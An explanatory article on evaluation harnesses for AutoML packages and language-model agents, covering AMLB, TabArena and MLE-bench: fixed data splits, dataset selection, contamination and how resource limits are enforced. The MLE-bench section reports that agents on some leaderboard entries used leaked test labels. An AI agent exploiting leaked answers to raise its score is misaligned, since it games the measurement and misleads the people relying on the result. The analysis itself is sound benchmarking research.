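# Standardised evaluation harnesses for machine-learning tools: fixed data, resource limits and the methods they exclude

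## What an evaluation harness does and why comparisons needed one

An evaluation harness is software that runs machine-learning tools under fixed conditions and scores their output by fixed rules. Every tool gets the same data, time and hardware, so readers can attribute differences in scores to the tools. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 57 harnesses, distinguishes the harness, which carries out the measurement, from the benchmark, which consists of the tasks, datasets, reference answers and metrics. In the workflow the study extracts, a harness sets up the environment, loads the model and data, runs the model, computes scores and reports the results.

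Most of those 57 harnesses test finished models. They send a batch of inputs to a language model, for instance, and grade what comes back. A harness for tools that build models has to supervise a process that can run for hours while the tool makes its own choices. AutoML (automated machine learning) packages, for example, take a dataset and select, tune and train a model without help from a person. Hyperparameter search methods do only the tuning. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts, such as the depth of a decision tree, and architecture search extends the idea to the layout of a neural network. Language-model agents build models by writing and running their own code. These categories now overlap. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), for example, tests language-model agents as hyperparameter searchers alongside conventional search methods, and its harness gives every agent the same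 task definitions, budget, number of interventions and scoring rules.

Papers on agents also use "harness" to mean the scaffolding of prompts, tools and control loops around a language model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares five such scaffolds under the same compute, time budget and underlying models. Each scaffold is part of the tool under test, while the evaluation harness is the separate system that keeps the test conditions equal.

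### One hour to predict who leaves

Suppose a company has a table of 5,000 customers with 21 columns, the last of which records whether the customer left. An AutoML package has one hour to build a model that predicts who leaves. These numbers match a real task, *churn*, in the OpenML AutoML Benchmark (AMLB). *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022) describes this harness for AutoML packages.

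The harness first splits the rows, for example into 4,500 for training and 500 for testing. The package receives the training rows complete. For the test rows it gets only the 20 descriptive columns, and the harness holds back the answers, or labels. The dataset, its target column, its fixed split and its metric together make up a task. For a yes-or-no question like this one, AMLB uses the metric AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn leaver above a randomly drawn stayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

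During the hour the package searches through candidates. A candidate is one complete recipe, for example "fill in the missing values, then fit a random forest of 500 trees". To choose between candidates the package needs scores, and it cannot take them from the rows on which it trained a candidate, since a flexible model can simply memorise those. So it sets aside some of the training data as validation data. A common way is cross-validation: divide the 4,500 rows into five parts of 900, train on four parts, score on the fifth, rotate until each part has served once, and average. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2020), in *Auto-Sklearn 2.0*, write the whole search as one constrained problem:

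$$\lambda^* \in \arg\min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \widehat{GE}(\mathcal{M}_\lambda, \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_{\lambda_i} < T$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for the choices that define a candidate, $\Lambda$ for all the candidates the package could try, $\widehat{GE}$ for the error estimated from the training data alone, $t_{\lambda_i}$ for the time taken to evaluate candidate $i$, and $T$ for the budget. If each candidate takes 90 seconds to cross-validate, a package can evaluate at most 40 within the one-hour budget. A package that stops evaluating weak candidates early can try more, and the harness should reward this.

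The model with the best of 40 validation scores wins partly because noise happened to raise its score, so that score tends to be too high. This excess is called selection bias, and it is the reason for keeping the 500 test rows apart and scoring the final model on them only once.

AMLB carries out such a run from a single command. Gijsbers (2024), in *The AutoML Benchmark*, gives the example `python runbenchmark.py autosklearn openml/s/271 1h8c`, which names the tool (auto-sklearn, an AutoML package), the collection of tasks, and a limit of one hour on eight processor cores. The harness then does the following:

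1. It installs the package and loads the task.
2. It configures the package with the time limit, the cores and the metric.
3. It hands over the training data and monitors the job.
4. It collects the predictions for the test rows and computes the score.

A short integration script connects the harness to the package. It takes in the data and the task description and must produce predictions, which go into a file in the format specified by the documentation of OpenML, the public repository of datasets and tasks that AMLB uses. For classification, the file has one column of probabilities per class, followed by the predicted class and the true class. The script therefore has access to the true labels and must keep them from the package.

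In a worked example in the OpenML documentation, the package FLAML ran on one split of a five-class dataset called *eucalyptus* with a limit of ten minutes. The result is only a single row, containing a score of −0.702976, the name of the metric, the random seed and a duration of 611 seconds, which is 11 seconds over the limit. The metric is log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true class, with the sign flipped so that higher is better. Spreading the probability evenly over the five classes would have scored −1.609.

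### The contract between harness and tool

In 2015 Feurer, Klein and colleagues, in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, defined the AutoML problem in a form that doubles as a contract. There are $n$ labelled training rows $(x_i, y_i)$ and $m$ test rows, of which the tool receives only the inputs $x_{n+1}, \dots, x_{n+m}$. It also receives a loss metric $L$ and a resource budget $b$, which in practice means processor or wall-clock time and memory. A tool is then a function $A$ that returns predictions,

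$$(\hat{y}_{n+1}, \dots, \hat{y}_{n+m}) = A(\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}},\, X_{\text{test}},\, L,\, b)$$

and the harness reduces them to one number:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\hat{y}_{n+j},\, y_{n+j})$$

(AUC compares pairs of rows, so it is not an average of losses per row. The harness computes it from the whole list of predictions, and the contract is otherwise the same.)

None of this depends on what happens inside $A$, so very different tools can be compared. Auto-sklearn searches with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores to pick the next candidate; TPOT evolves candidates by genetic programming; AutoGluon combines a predetermined set of models without searching. However, a score applies only to the package as a whole. If auto-sklearn beats TPOT, the cause could be its search method, the way it combines models or the way it uses several cores. Gijsbers,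 Bueno and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their design.

A tool that needs further input does not fit the function. Some search methods improve by reading scores as they run, which is called evaluation feedback. This is harmless when the package computes the scores from its own validation rows, but the function has no argument for test-set feedback, which comes from the rows that will decide the result. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a random search that appeared to beat established packages partly because it reported the best of dozens of test-set evaluations. Other tools depend on auxiliary data that the task did not supply, meaning extra tables, documents from the web, or knowledge stored before the run. Meta-learning, which uses results on earlier datasets to decide where to start on a new one, is an awkward case because the stored results are already inside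 $A$ when the clock starts and the call looks like any other. A language model's training raises the same problem, and if it included the test data or published solutions to the task, the result is affected by contamination. A commercial service that runs on its vendor's servers uses a machine outside the budget $b$, and an interactive system needs a person. Some benchmarks allow such tools in a separate track with its own rules.

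### Comparisons without a common harness

In *Benchmark and Survey of Automated Machine Learning Frameworks* (2019), Zöller and Huber counted two published benchmarks of AutoML methods. One was the first version of AMLB. For the other, *Benchmarking Automatic Machine Learning Frameworks* (2018), Balaji and Allen ran four open-source packages on 57 classification and 30 regression datasets with ten random seeds each, for a total of 3,480 runs.

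Balaji and Allen tried to configure the packages consistently, but the packages' limitations prevented it. They scored classification by weighted F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. H2O AutoML could not optimise weighted F1, so they had it optimise log loss and still ranked it by F1 with the rest. The package auto_ml had no time limit setting, so they switched off its hyperparameter tuning to make it finish. H2O also kept running out of memory in the software containers they had planned to use, so they ran it outside the containers and lowered its time limit from 3.5 hours to 1.5 in half-hour steps.

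On classification, the scaled median scores were 0.753 for auto-sklearn, 0.679 for TPOT, 0.540 for H2O and 0.420 for auto_ml. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gaps is due to the packages themselves. H2O was optimising for a different target, and auto_ml ran without tuning, a large part of what an AutoML package is for. Balaji and Allen themselves blamed the missing tuning for auto_ml's poor results on large regression datasets. The use of containers probably matters less, since the processor and memory limits stayed the same and containers slow programs only slightly. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues count all three as flaws that make the results incomparable. Two members of that team work at H2O.ai, the company that makes H2O, but the facts are all in Balaji and Allen's own account.

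A 2021 paper by Ferreira and colleagues on predicting protein abundance compared AutoML tools under unequal time limits. According to the AMLB team's review, H2O AutoML had six hours and GAMA had one. TPOT had no time limit, only a cap of 1,000 generations with 250 pipelines in each. That cap allows about 250,000 candidates, and how long they take depends on the data. The comparison was a minor part of the paper, which gave no reason for the different budgets.

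Papers also differed in the data they used. The same review cites three AutoML papers published at about the same time, in 2018 and 2019, by the groups of Drori, Rakotoarison and Gil. Each used a different collection of datasets, so their results cannot be compared directly. Several groups had used an older collection, from the 2013 paper that introduced the package Auto-WEKA, but it no longer revealed differences between current packages. Researchers who choose their own data can also make a method look better than it is without intending to. Gijsbers gives the example of researchers interested in biomedical data who develop and test their method on it, and so never see the method's weaknesses on other kinds of data.

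Running somebody else's software is also easy to get wrong. Gijsbers recalls papers reporting that a competing package had failed, when the cause, such as an outdated release or a wrong setting, was obvious from the paper or a few minutes with the code.

### AMLB and MLE-bench

Gijsbers, Erin LeDell and Janek Thomas began work on AMLB in the summer of 2018 to address these problems. *An Open Source AutoML Benchmark* (Gijsbers, LeDell and colleagues, 2019) presented the first version, which compared four packages on 39 datasets. The later study covers nine packages and 104 tasks, all using tabular data. A package must return a prediction for every test row. Its developers often write the integration script or help with it, which makes a rival less likely to misconfigure the package.

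A shared harness can still contain mistakes, but it collects them in one code base, where other people can find them. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 problem reports from users of the 57 harnesses they studied and attributed 8.3% to code that ran without an error message but gave wrong results. Such a fault can distort every comparison made with the harness, rather than the results of a single paper, but a fault in public code needs fixing only once.

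*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at OpenAI, applies the same idea to language-model agents. Its 75 tasks are past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best predictive model. The agent works offline and must return a CSV file of predictions. The harness grades the file and compares the result with the human entrants' scores to decide whether the agent would have won a medal.

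Kaggle often lets entrants submit up to five times a day and see a score each time. MLE-bench instead provides a server that checks whether a file is valid but gives no score, and an agent can use it without limit. Some of the agents' developers state the same restriction for their own runs. In the MLE-bench experiments of *ScienceFlow* (2026), an agent for long research tasks, the agent receives neither the test labels nor any feedback derived from them, and only the final scorer uses the test set.

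## Fixed datasets and splits: what every tool is given

AMLB takes its data from OpenML suites, which are machine-readable lists of tasks. Each task records which rows are for training and which are for testing. Gijsbers and colleagues built two suites, one of 71 classification tasks and one of 33 regression tasks. They put time and memory limits in a separate file, so a user can run the same task with a limit of one hour and then again with four.

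### Shared folds and column types

OpenML stores a partition of the 5,000 rows of *churn* into ten parts, called folds. The harness runs each package ten times, each time holding back a different fold of 500 rows for testing and providing the other 4,500 for training. Within a run, the package can divide its training rows in any way to choose between candidates.

Every package gets the same folds because test sets of this size are noisy. Suppose two packages both classify 90% of customers correctly in the long run. On 500 randomly drawn rows, the measured accuracy of either one has a standard deviation of

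$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.013,$$

or 1.3 percentage points. If each package had its own random test rows, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, even though the packages are equally good. On shared rows, only the customers that exactly one package gets right affect the difference. If those make up 4% of the rows, the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{0.04/500}$, or about 0.9 points.

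The harness also gives every package the same information about the columns. Some packages read files in formats such as CSV or Parquet, while others take Python objects, and not all of these formats record column types. In a CSV file, a column containing the numbers 1, 2 and 3 could hold quantities or codes for three regions. Where the format lacks this information, AMLB passes it to the package separately.

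### Which datasets AMLB admits

Gijsbers and colleagues drew their datasets from earlier AutoML papers, competitions and machine-learning benchmarks, using criteria they had set in advance.

| Requirement | What it keeps out |
| --- | --- |
| Hard enough to separate the tools | Datasets that simple models solve perfectly, or on which every tool scores the same |
| Similar to real data-science problems | Most artificial problems and most recognition of images from raw pixels |
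| No free text | Text columns that a package cannot sensibly treat as categories |
| Varied subjects | Many datasets from one field, such as the six on software defects in an older OpenML suite |
| Independent rows from one distribution | Time series and repeated measurements |
| Freely available and hosted on OpenML | Data that people may use only on one platform |

They also removed near-duplicates and datasets in which another column gives away the label. They made a few exceptions, keeping the artificial chess dataset *kr-vs-kp* because so many researchers use it, and the *airlines* datasets "for historical reasons".

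Rows must be independent because the folds are random. If a table contains several visits by the same patient, a random split can put some visits in the training data and others in the test data, and a model can score well by identifying the patient. If the data were collected over time, a random split lets a model train on later rows and be tested on earlier ones.

The exclusions also reflect what AutoML packages could do at the time. Most treated text columns as categories and did not support time series, so Gijsbers and colleagues left both out, though they acknowledged that many interesting real problems involve text. A package that handles text well gains no advantage from this on AMLB. Large datasets are scarce in the suites because few are both open and free of text.

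### TabArena's stricter selection

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark for tabular data, shows that the choice of datasets depends heavily on how people apply such criteria. It collected the 1,053 datasets used in 13 earlier studies, including AMLB, and kept 51. Only 15 of AMLB's 104 datasets were among them.

Two members of the team checked the datasets by hand, because repositories rarely record the information needed for the selection. They often had to read the paper that introduced a dataset to find out whether a random split suits it or whether a formula generated its labels. After they had applied every criterion except independence, 119 datasets remained. The independence rule removed 68 of these because they needed a split by time or by group.

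AMLB had the same rule, but the 68 datasets came from all 13 studies, and TabArena recorded only the first problem noticed in each dataset. The figures therefore do not show how many of AMLB's other 89 tasks broke the rule. Some of TabArena's criteria also concern scope, so a sound dataset can fail them. TabArena excluded all data derived from images, text or audio, datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, and tables that nobody had published for a prediction task.

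Earlier benchmarks used datasets that shared a name and source but had different columns, preprocessing or even targets. On OpenML, a second "version" may be another upload under the same name. Two papers' results on a dataset of the same name were therefore often not comparable. A harness avoids this problem by referring to a numbered task.

TabArena also splits its data differently from AMLB. For datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, it runs three-fold cross-validation ten times, with new folds each time, which gives 30 splits. For larger datasets, it does this three times, which gives nine. On a table of 1,000 rows, AMLB trains on 900 rows and tests on 100, ten times, while TabArena trains on about 667 and tests on about 333, 30 times. This makes TabArena's averages steadier but gives each model less data to learn from.

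TabArena also fixes the validation procedure for most models, using eight-fold cross-validation within the training data. This suits a benchmark of individual models, such as random forests and neural networks. AMLB leaves validation to the package, since choosing a good procedure is part of what a package does. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) reuses TabArena's 51 tasks, which range from 748 to 150,000 rows, and their partitions.

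### How MLE-bench splits Kaggle data again

MLE-bench covers much of what the two tabular benchmarks leave out, including images, text and audio. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the community competitions, which go through less rigorous checks, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two engineers looked at each competition in the final set of 75. The selection criteria included a metric that the harness could compute locally, a licence that allowed the use, and training and test data from the same distribution. They set aside another seven competitions for developing agents.

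Kaggle often keeps a competition's test labels secret even after the competition ends. MLE-bench therefore has a preparation script for each competition, which usually holds back 10% of the public training data as a new test set. Users download the data from Kaggle and run the scripts themselves.

The exceptions to the 10% rule show how much judgement this takes:

- A competition on New York taxi fares had 55 million training rows and 9,914 test rows. A tenth of the training data would have been 5.5 million rows, so the new test set has 9,914.
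- For a competition on fashion purchases, the test set is the last seven days of transactions.
- For a competition on lung disease, the script holds back whole patients.
- A competition on kidney images had only eight labelled images. Three became the test set, leaving five for training.
- For a few competitions, including one on insulting comments, the original test labels had become public, and MLE-bench keeps the original split.

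Because each competition has its own script, MLE-bench can respect time and patient groups, which random folds cannot.

The harness compares tools with human entrants using a snapshot of the competition's private leaderboard, which is Kaggle's final ranking. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, for example, a score that would have reached the top 10% earns a bronze medal. But the human entrants could train on all the public training data, and Kaggle scored them on different test rows. Chan and colleagues checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored similarly on the old and new test sets, and expect the scores to be comparable, "especially on average".

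In a single competition, a small change in score can decide the medal. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) lists AUC thresholds of 0.99818 for bronze and 0.99823 for gold in a Kaggle practice competition from May 2022. Replacing the test rows can easily move a score by more than the 0.00005 between them.

### Label leaks and postponed repairs

MLE-bench's maintainers publicly list known problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. In four of them, the files that the agent receives reveal the test labels:

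- In the kidney competition, the script copied the annotation of each test image into the agent's folder. The annotation contains the same outlines that the agent has to predict.
- In a competition on locating smartphones, the script removed the file of true positions but left the log of the reference receiver from which the organisers had calculated them.
- In a competition on recognising gestures, the test archive is an exact copy of a labelled part of the training data.
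- In a competition on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed, one column contains the username of the giver, if known, which gives away the outcome.

Other faults make a task harder or distort it. In a chemistry competition, the script left out the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle gave human entrants. In a speech-recognition competition, the test set contains a much wider range of labels than it should. The list also includes three competitions, including the May 2022 one, whose leaderboards are so crowded that the top score is barely above the median.

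The maintainers postponed the repairs because changing a task would invalidate the results already on the leaderboard. They plan to release all the repairs together in a second version and to label results by version. Until then, entrants must include the faulty competitions in their overall scores, and the leaderboard marks entries whose authors report that their agent used leaked labels.

The four leaks affect four of the 75 tasks, so they can add at most 5.3 percentage points to a medal rate. The two highest entries on the leaderboard, at 77.8% and 62.7%, both carry the mark, while the third, at 61.3%, does not. The leaks could explain why the second entry ranks above the third, but they are too small to explain the first entry's lead.

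Every agent gets the same leaky files, so the conditions are equal in a narrow sense. But on those tasks, the score partly measures whether an agent finds and uses the leak.

Other researchers have to choose between the faulty tasks and their own repairs. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* repaired four tasks, three with leaks and the one with missing molecular structures. It kept the splits and hidden answers and changed only the files the agent sees. It used the repaired tasks to compare agents from different groups, but ran most of its experiments on individual components with the original files. Scores on the repaired tasks are more meaningful, but they are not directly comparable with the official leaderboard.

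### MLE-bench medals and Kaggle medals

Kulibaba and colleagues tested whether MLE-bench medals correspond to real Kaggle medals. Some old competitions still accept late submissions, which Kaggle scores on the original hidden test set. The team ran six combinations of agent and language model on such competitions from MLE-bench's easiest group, and compared the medal rates under MLE-bench's scoring and Kaggle's.

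| Language model | Agent | Medals on Kaggle | Medals on MLE-bench | Medals on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master | 13% | 27% | 7% |
| o1-preview | RD-Agent | 13% | 27% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MLE-STAR | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| o1-preview | AIDE | 7% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RD-Agent | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIDE | 7% | 13% | 0% |

All six combinations did better on MLE-bench than on Kaggle, which Kulibaba and colleagues attribute to the new test sets. But the medal counts are small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 15 competitions, which would mean 18 medals on MLE-bench and nine on Kaggle across all six combinations. Each combination ran only once.

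If the new test sets were simply easier, nearly every Kaggle medal should have a matching medal on MLE-bench, but only three of the nine do (last column). Chance probably explains much of the disagreement, since a slightly different score can move an agent across a medal threshold. The comparison is good evidence that an MLE-bench medal in a particular competition is a poor predictor of the agent's result on the real leaderboard, but weaker evidence that MLE-bench doubles medal rates in general. Kulibaba and colleagues were also proposing their own benchmark, and they left their own agent out of this comparison.

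### Public and private data

Anyone can download AMLB's data, rerun a package and check a published result, but developers can also use the data to improve their packages. Gijsbers and colleagues point out that suitable free datasets are scarce, so developers repeatedly test their packages on AMLB's and change them in response. After enough rounds, the package is tuned to the benchmark, even if it never trained on a test row.

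They considered two remedies. Collecting new datasets would take prohibitive effort and would help only for a while, because developers could tune to the new data as soon as it was public. Keeping the data private would prevent this, but independent researchers could no longer fully reproduce the results. They chose public data and hoped that the suites were large and general enough to limit the problem, which they admit is "difficult to guarantee".

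Public data can also contaminate results, because an agent's language model may already have trained on it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports leaks of 96% of the test examples in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of those in OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. A memorised answer earns full marks on those benchmarks. On MLE-bench, memorisation helps less directly because the agent still has to build a working model. Chan and colleagues nevertheless accept that the agent's language model may have trained on the competitions, their solutions and even the test data.

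Competitions can keep data private for a limited time. In a series of AutoML challenges that Guyon and colleagues described in 2019, entrants submitted code and the organisers ran it on datasets the entrants had not seen. Some of the datasets were new, and others were public ones that the organisers had reformatted to hide their origin. The disguise later caused trouble when Erickson and colleagues sorted through older benchmarks and found datasets from AutoML challenges under meaningless names. Many were altered copies of datasets already in the same benchmarks.

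Another compromise is late submission to Kaggle, which Kulibaba and colleagues used for their benchmark, Kompete-bench. Kaggle holds the labels, but any researcher can submit predictions and get a score. This works only while Kaggle keeps the competition open. An agent's developers also get a test score after every submission, which they can use to choose between versions.

Public data can disappear too. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems*, had to drop a competition on financial markets from their benchmark because its dataset became inaccessible after they began.

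### Renewing the data

Many benchmark developers now prefer to keep the data public and replace it regularly. Chan and colleagues suggest adding new Kaggle competitions to MLE-bench to stay ahead of contamination. MLE-Dojo, an agent environment with more than 200 Kaggle challenges, promises continuing updates to its evaluation tasks. Erickson and colleagues call TabArena a "living benchmark". They give it version numbers, publish their notes on every dataset, and invite others to dispute their decisions or contribute data.

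Renewing a benchmark, like repairing MLE-bench, means that scores from different versions are not comparable until somebody reruns the older tools. Rerunning is often practical for tabular models, but one pass through MLE-bench's 75 competitions at 24 hours each takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, before any repeats.

For language-model agents, researchers can also restrict the test to competitions that opened after the model's training data ends. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) adopted this rule for nine tabular tasks given to agents running on GPT-5-mini. Five of the nine come from the 2025 season of Kaggle's practice series, but the list also includes *Spaceship Titanic*, a practice competition that opened in 2022, years before GPT-5-mini. Dates are easy to get wrong. A task that is new for one model may also be old for a later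 one, so a fair comparison of several models can use only tasks that are newer than all of them.

Even a task that passes the date test may not show how much contamination contributed to earlier scores. Kompete-bench combines 15 older competitions from MLE-bench with 11 from 2024 and 2025. Kulibaba and colleagues' own agent beat an average of 47.6% of human entrants in the older competitions and 14.0% in the recent ones, while AIDE beat 32.5% and 3.1%. No agent won a medal in any of the recent competitions.

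Memorised solutions could explain part of this drop, but the recent competitions are also harder, and their human entrants had newer tools than those who competed a decade ago. A failed submission counted as beating nobody, and in three of the 11 recent competitions none of the five agents made a valid submission. Two of the 11 are also in MLE-bench, so the recent group was not entirely new.

New competitions can also build on old ones. Jin and colleagues cite two contests in mathematical reasoning, the second of which explicitly continued the first. One gold-medal solution to the second reused code from the winner of the first. An agent that knows the first contest has an advantage in the second, but so does an experienced human entrant. Jin and colleagues therefore allow an agent to learn from other competitions only if the target competition could not have influenced them. They selected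 12 target competitions, mostly recent, and fixed the other 148 in their benchmark as permitted sources.

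## Time, memory and hardware limits, and how they are enforced

In AMLB's main experiments, each package has either one or four hours to search for a model. Gijsbers and colleagues ran every job on the same type of rented machine, Amazon's m5.2xlarge, which has eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and no graphics processor (GPU). Anyone can rent this type of machine, so other researchers can repeat the runs without a private cluster.

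The time limit covers only the search. AMLB allows another hour for loading the data, predicting the test rows and cleaning up. It leaves this hour out of the limit it passes to the package, since the package could otherwise use it to search for longer. With a one-hour limit, the harness therefore records a timeout only after two hours.

The time a tool actually uses (the realised time) can differ a lot from the limit the harness sets (the nominal budget). Some packages never exceeded AMLB's limit by more than a few minutes, others regularly overran it by more, and several tended to stop long before it. All of these runs count as valid, and AMLB's rankings do not correct for the difference, so a package that searches for 80 minutes is ranked directly against one that stops after 50.

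AMLB also passes each package its core and memory limits, but some packages ignore them. Such a package may use all 64 cores of a workstation even if its limit is eight. When AMLB runs on Amazon's cloud, it uses the limits to choose the machine, and a package cannot use cores that the machine does not have. The disk space limit works only in this mode. Someone who runs AMLB on their own computer may therefore have weaker limits than those used for the published results.

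### Stopping a run on time

Suppose a tool has a time limit of 60 seconds and already has a good candidate model. At second 55, it starts to fit another, which needs 40 seconds. The outcome depends on how the harness or the tool enforces the limit.

| Method | What happens to the new fit | When the run ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tool checks the clock between candidates | It finishes and counts | Second 95 |
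| The tool interrupts itself with a timer | It stops after five seconds, and the tool returns the earlier candidate | Just after second 60 |
| An outside process kills the tool at the limit | It dies with the tool | Second 60 |
| An outside process allows 60 seconds of leeway | It finishes and counts | Second 95 |
| A control group allows 60 seconds of processor time | It dies after 1.25 seconds, if it uses four cores | Just after second 56 |
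| The harness pins the tool to certain cores and does nothing else | It finishes and counts | Depends on the tool |

Checking the limit only between candidates is easy to program, but one slow candidate can cause a long overrun. A tool can reduce this risk by estimating how much time or memory a candidate will need before starting it. The random forest that AMLB uses as a baseline grows ten trees at a time and stops when the next ten are projected to take it past 90% of its time or memory limit. In the example, a tool with a good estimate would stop at second 55 and leave only five seconds unused.

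A timer inside the tool is stricter, though it may take effect late. In Python, the handler for a timer signal has to wait until a call into compiled code returns, and much of model fitting happens in such calls. A tool can avoid this delay by running each fit in a separate process that it can kill. Some models are also usable before training finishes. AutoGluon, for example, can stop an iterative algorithm early and keep the model it has so far, so the five seconds need not be wasted.

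Both methods work only if the tool complies, so a harness also needs an outside process that can end the run. Killing a tool destroys everything it holds in memory, including the good candidate from before second 55, so a tool that writes its predictions only at the end has nothing to submit. Saving predictions after every improvement avoids this. AMLB's leeway protects tools that write only at the end, but it also lets others overrun.

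A program that monitors a tool from outside can miss some of the processes the tool runs. *Evaluating Datalog Tools for Meta-reasoning over OWL 2 QL* (2024), a comparison of logic-programming systems, measured most of its tools with a program called Pyrunlim. One tool, LogicBlox, started further processes, and Pyrunlim failed to count part of the resources they used, so the study measured LogicBlox with BenchExec, a benchmarking program that relies on control groups. The same problem arises in AutoML. H2O AutoML does its work in a Java program while AMLB is written in Python, so a harness that killed only the Python side could leave the Java side running.

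Control groups, a Linux kernel feature, divide resources such as processor time, memory and input/output among groups of processes, according to *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026). When a tool starts another process, that process normally joins the tool's group, so the harness can measure and limit their combined resource use.

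Some harnesses limit processor time, unlike AMLB. *Parallel Program Analysis on Path Ranges* (2024), a study of software that checks programs for errors, used BenchExec to give each tool 15 minutes of processor time on four cores, with 15 GB of memory. A tool that keeps all four cores busy uses up its 15 minutes in three minutes and 45 seconds. The study's proposed method runs two analyses on each program, which had to share the allowance.

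AMLB measures elapsed time, not processor time. In one hour, a package that keeps all eight processors busy gets eight processor-hours of computation, while a package that uses only one gets one. Elapsed time therefore rewards tools that run in parallel, unlike processor time. It is closer to what a user with an eight-core machine cares about, but processor time is fairer for comparing how efficiently search methods use computation.

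Pinning ties a run to particular cores. When several runs share a machine, this ensures that a second of one run allows about as much computation as a second of another. Pinning alone never ends a run. *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code* (2020) could not use BenchExec on its computers, so it gave each run its own cores with the Linux command `taskset` and limited memory and processor time with a separate script.

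### Several runs on one machine

In the *churn* example, a package could cross-validate 40 candidates in an hour if each took 90 seconds. If the harness starts two such runs on the same eight cores, and both try to use all eight, each gets about half of the computing power. A candidate then takes about three minutes, so each run completes only 20 in the hour, although the nominal budget and the logged time are unchanged. A tool that happened to run alone would have an advantage that no reader could detect from the published settings.

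Giving each run four cores of its own makes the conditions equal, but runs can still slow each other down because cores on one chip usually share part of the cache and the connection to memory. Hyper-threading also makes one physical core appear to the operating system as two, so two runs with separate "cores" can still compete for the same hardware. The automotive study used machines with hyper-threading switched off.

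Memory shortages can cause outright failures. *AgentCgroup* (2026) replayed the memory use of three coding-agent sessions on one computer, at 50 times the original speed. The sessions needed about 1,233 MB in total but had only 1,100 MB. Without isolation, the operating system killed one of the three. With Linux control groups, all three finished, because the system delayed memory requests from the two low-priority sessions. The high-priority session took 2.8% longer.

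That is a good result for a company that serves many users, but in a benchmark with a clock-time limit, the delayed tools would get less done in the same time. It is better for a benchmark to reserve a fixed amount of memory for each run and start fewer runs at once. AMLB avoids this problem in its cloud mode by giving each run its own machine, and it can spread a benchmark over hundreds of machines.

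### Shorter budgets and early stopping

Separate machines make a full benchmark expensive. For one tool, AMLB has 104 tasks with ten folds each, and every fold needs a one-hour run and a four-hour run on eight cores:

$$104 \times 10 \times 8 \times (1 + 4) = 41{,}600 \text{ core-hours}$$

This is 5,200 hours on the eight-core machine, or about seven months if the runs are done one after another. *AutoML Benchmark with Shorter Time Constraints and Early Stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) rounds the figure to 40,000 core-hours and points out that AMLB never justified its choice of one and four hours. The paper tests 11 AutoML tools on all 104 tasks with budgets of 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes. A full pass with five-minute runs takes about 693 core-hours, a sixtieth of the time the standard benchmark needs.

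The table shows each tool's average rank, where lower is better. The ranking leaves out three of the 11 tools because of technical problems or doubts about how they had used the benchmark's datasets. AutoGluon appears in three configurations.

| Tool | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGluon, best quality | 2.52 | 2.64 | 2.52 | 2.65 |
| AutoGluon, high quality | 3.72 | 4.07 | 4.20 | 4.43 |
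| AutoGluon, high quality with fast predictions | 5.15 | 5.04 | 4.71 | 5.29 |
| LightAutoML | 5.68 | 5.38 | 5.40 | 5.17 |
| FLAML | 5.71 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 5.36 |
| MLJAR | 6.16 | 6.57 | 6.14 | 6.54 |
| H2O AutoML | 6.42 | 6.09 | 5.89 | 6.14 |
| auto-sklearn | 6.82 | 6.75 | 8.41 | 7.17 |
| GAMA | 7.85 | 8.67 | 8.76 | 9.31 |
| TPOT | 9.05 | 8.41 | 8.53 | 8.44 |

When the time limit is cut from 60 minutes to five, only three pairs of adjacent tools swap places in the ranking, and the correlation between the rankings at any two time limits is above 0.96. Five-minute runs therefore produce nearly the same ranking of average performance as one-hour runs.

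The size of the datasets is probably part of the reason. Only nine of the 104 tasks have more than 500,000 rows, and only 14 have more than 1,000 columns. On two-class tasks, most of the improvement came in the first five minutes, and GAMA had the largest average gain after that, about 3%. A benchmark with larger tables could easily produce less stable rankings.

The rankings also agreed less on some single tasks than the averages suggest. On datasets with more than 1,000 columns, the five-minute and one-hour rankings often differed. For seven tasks, the correlation with the one-hour ranking was 0.6 or lower at all three shorter budgets. One of these is *arcene*, which has 10,000 columns and 100 rows. Others, such as *tecator* with 240 rows, are so small that the order of the tools may be due to chance at any budget. Five-minute runs are therefore a poor guide to the best tool for a particular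 dataset.

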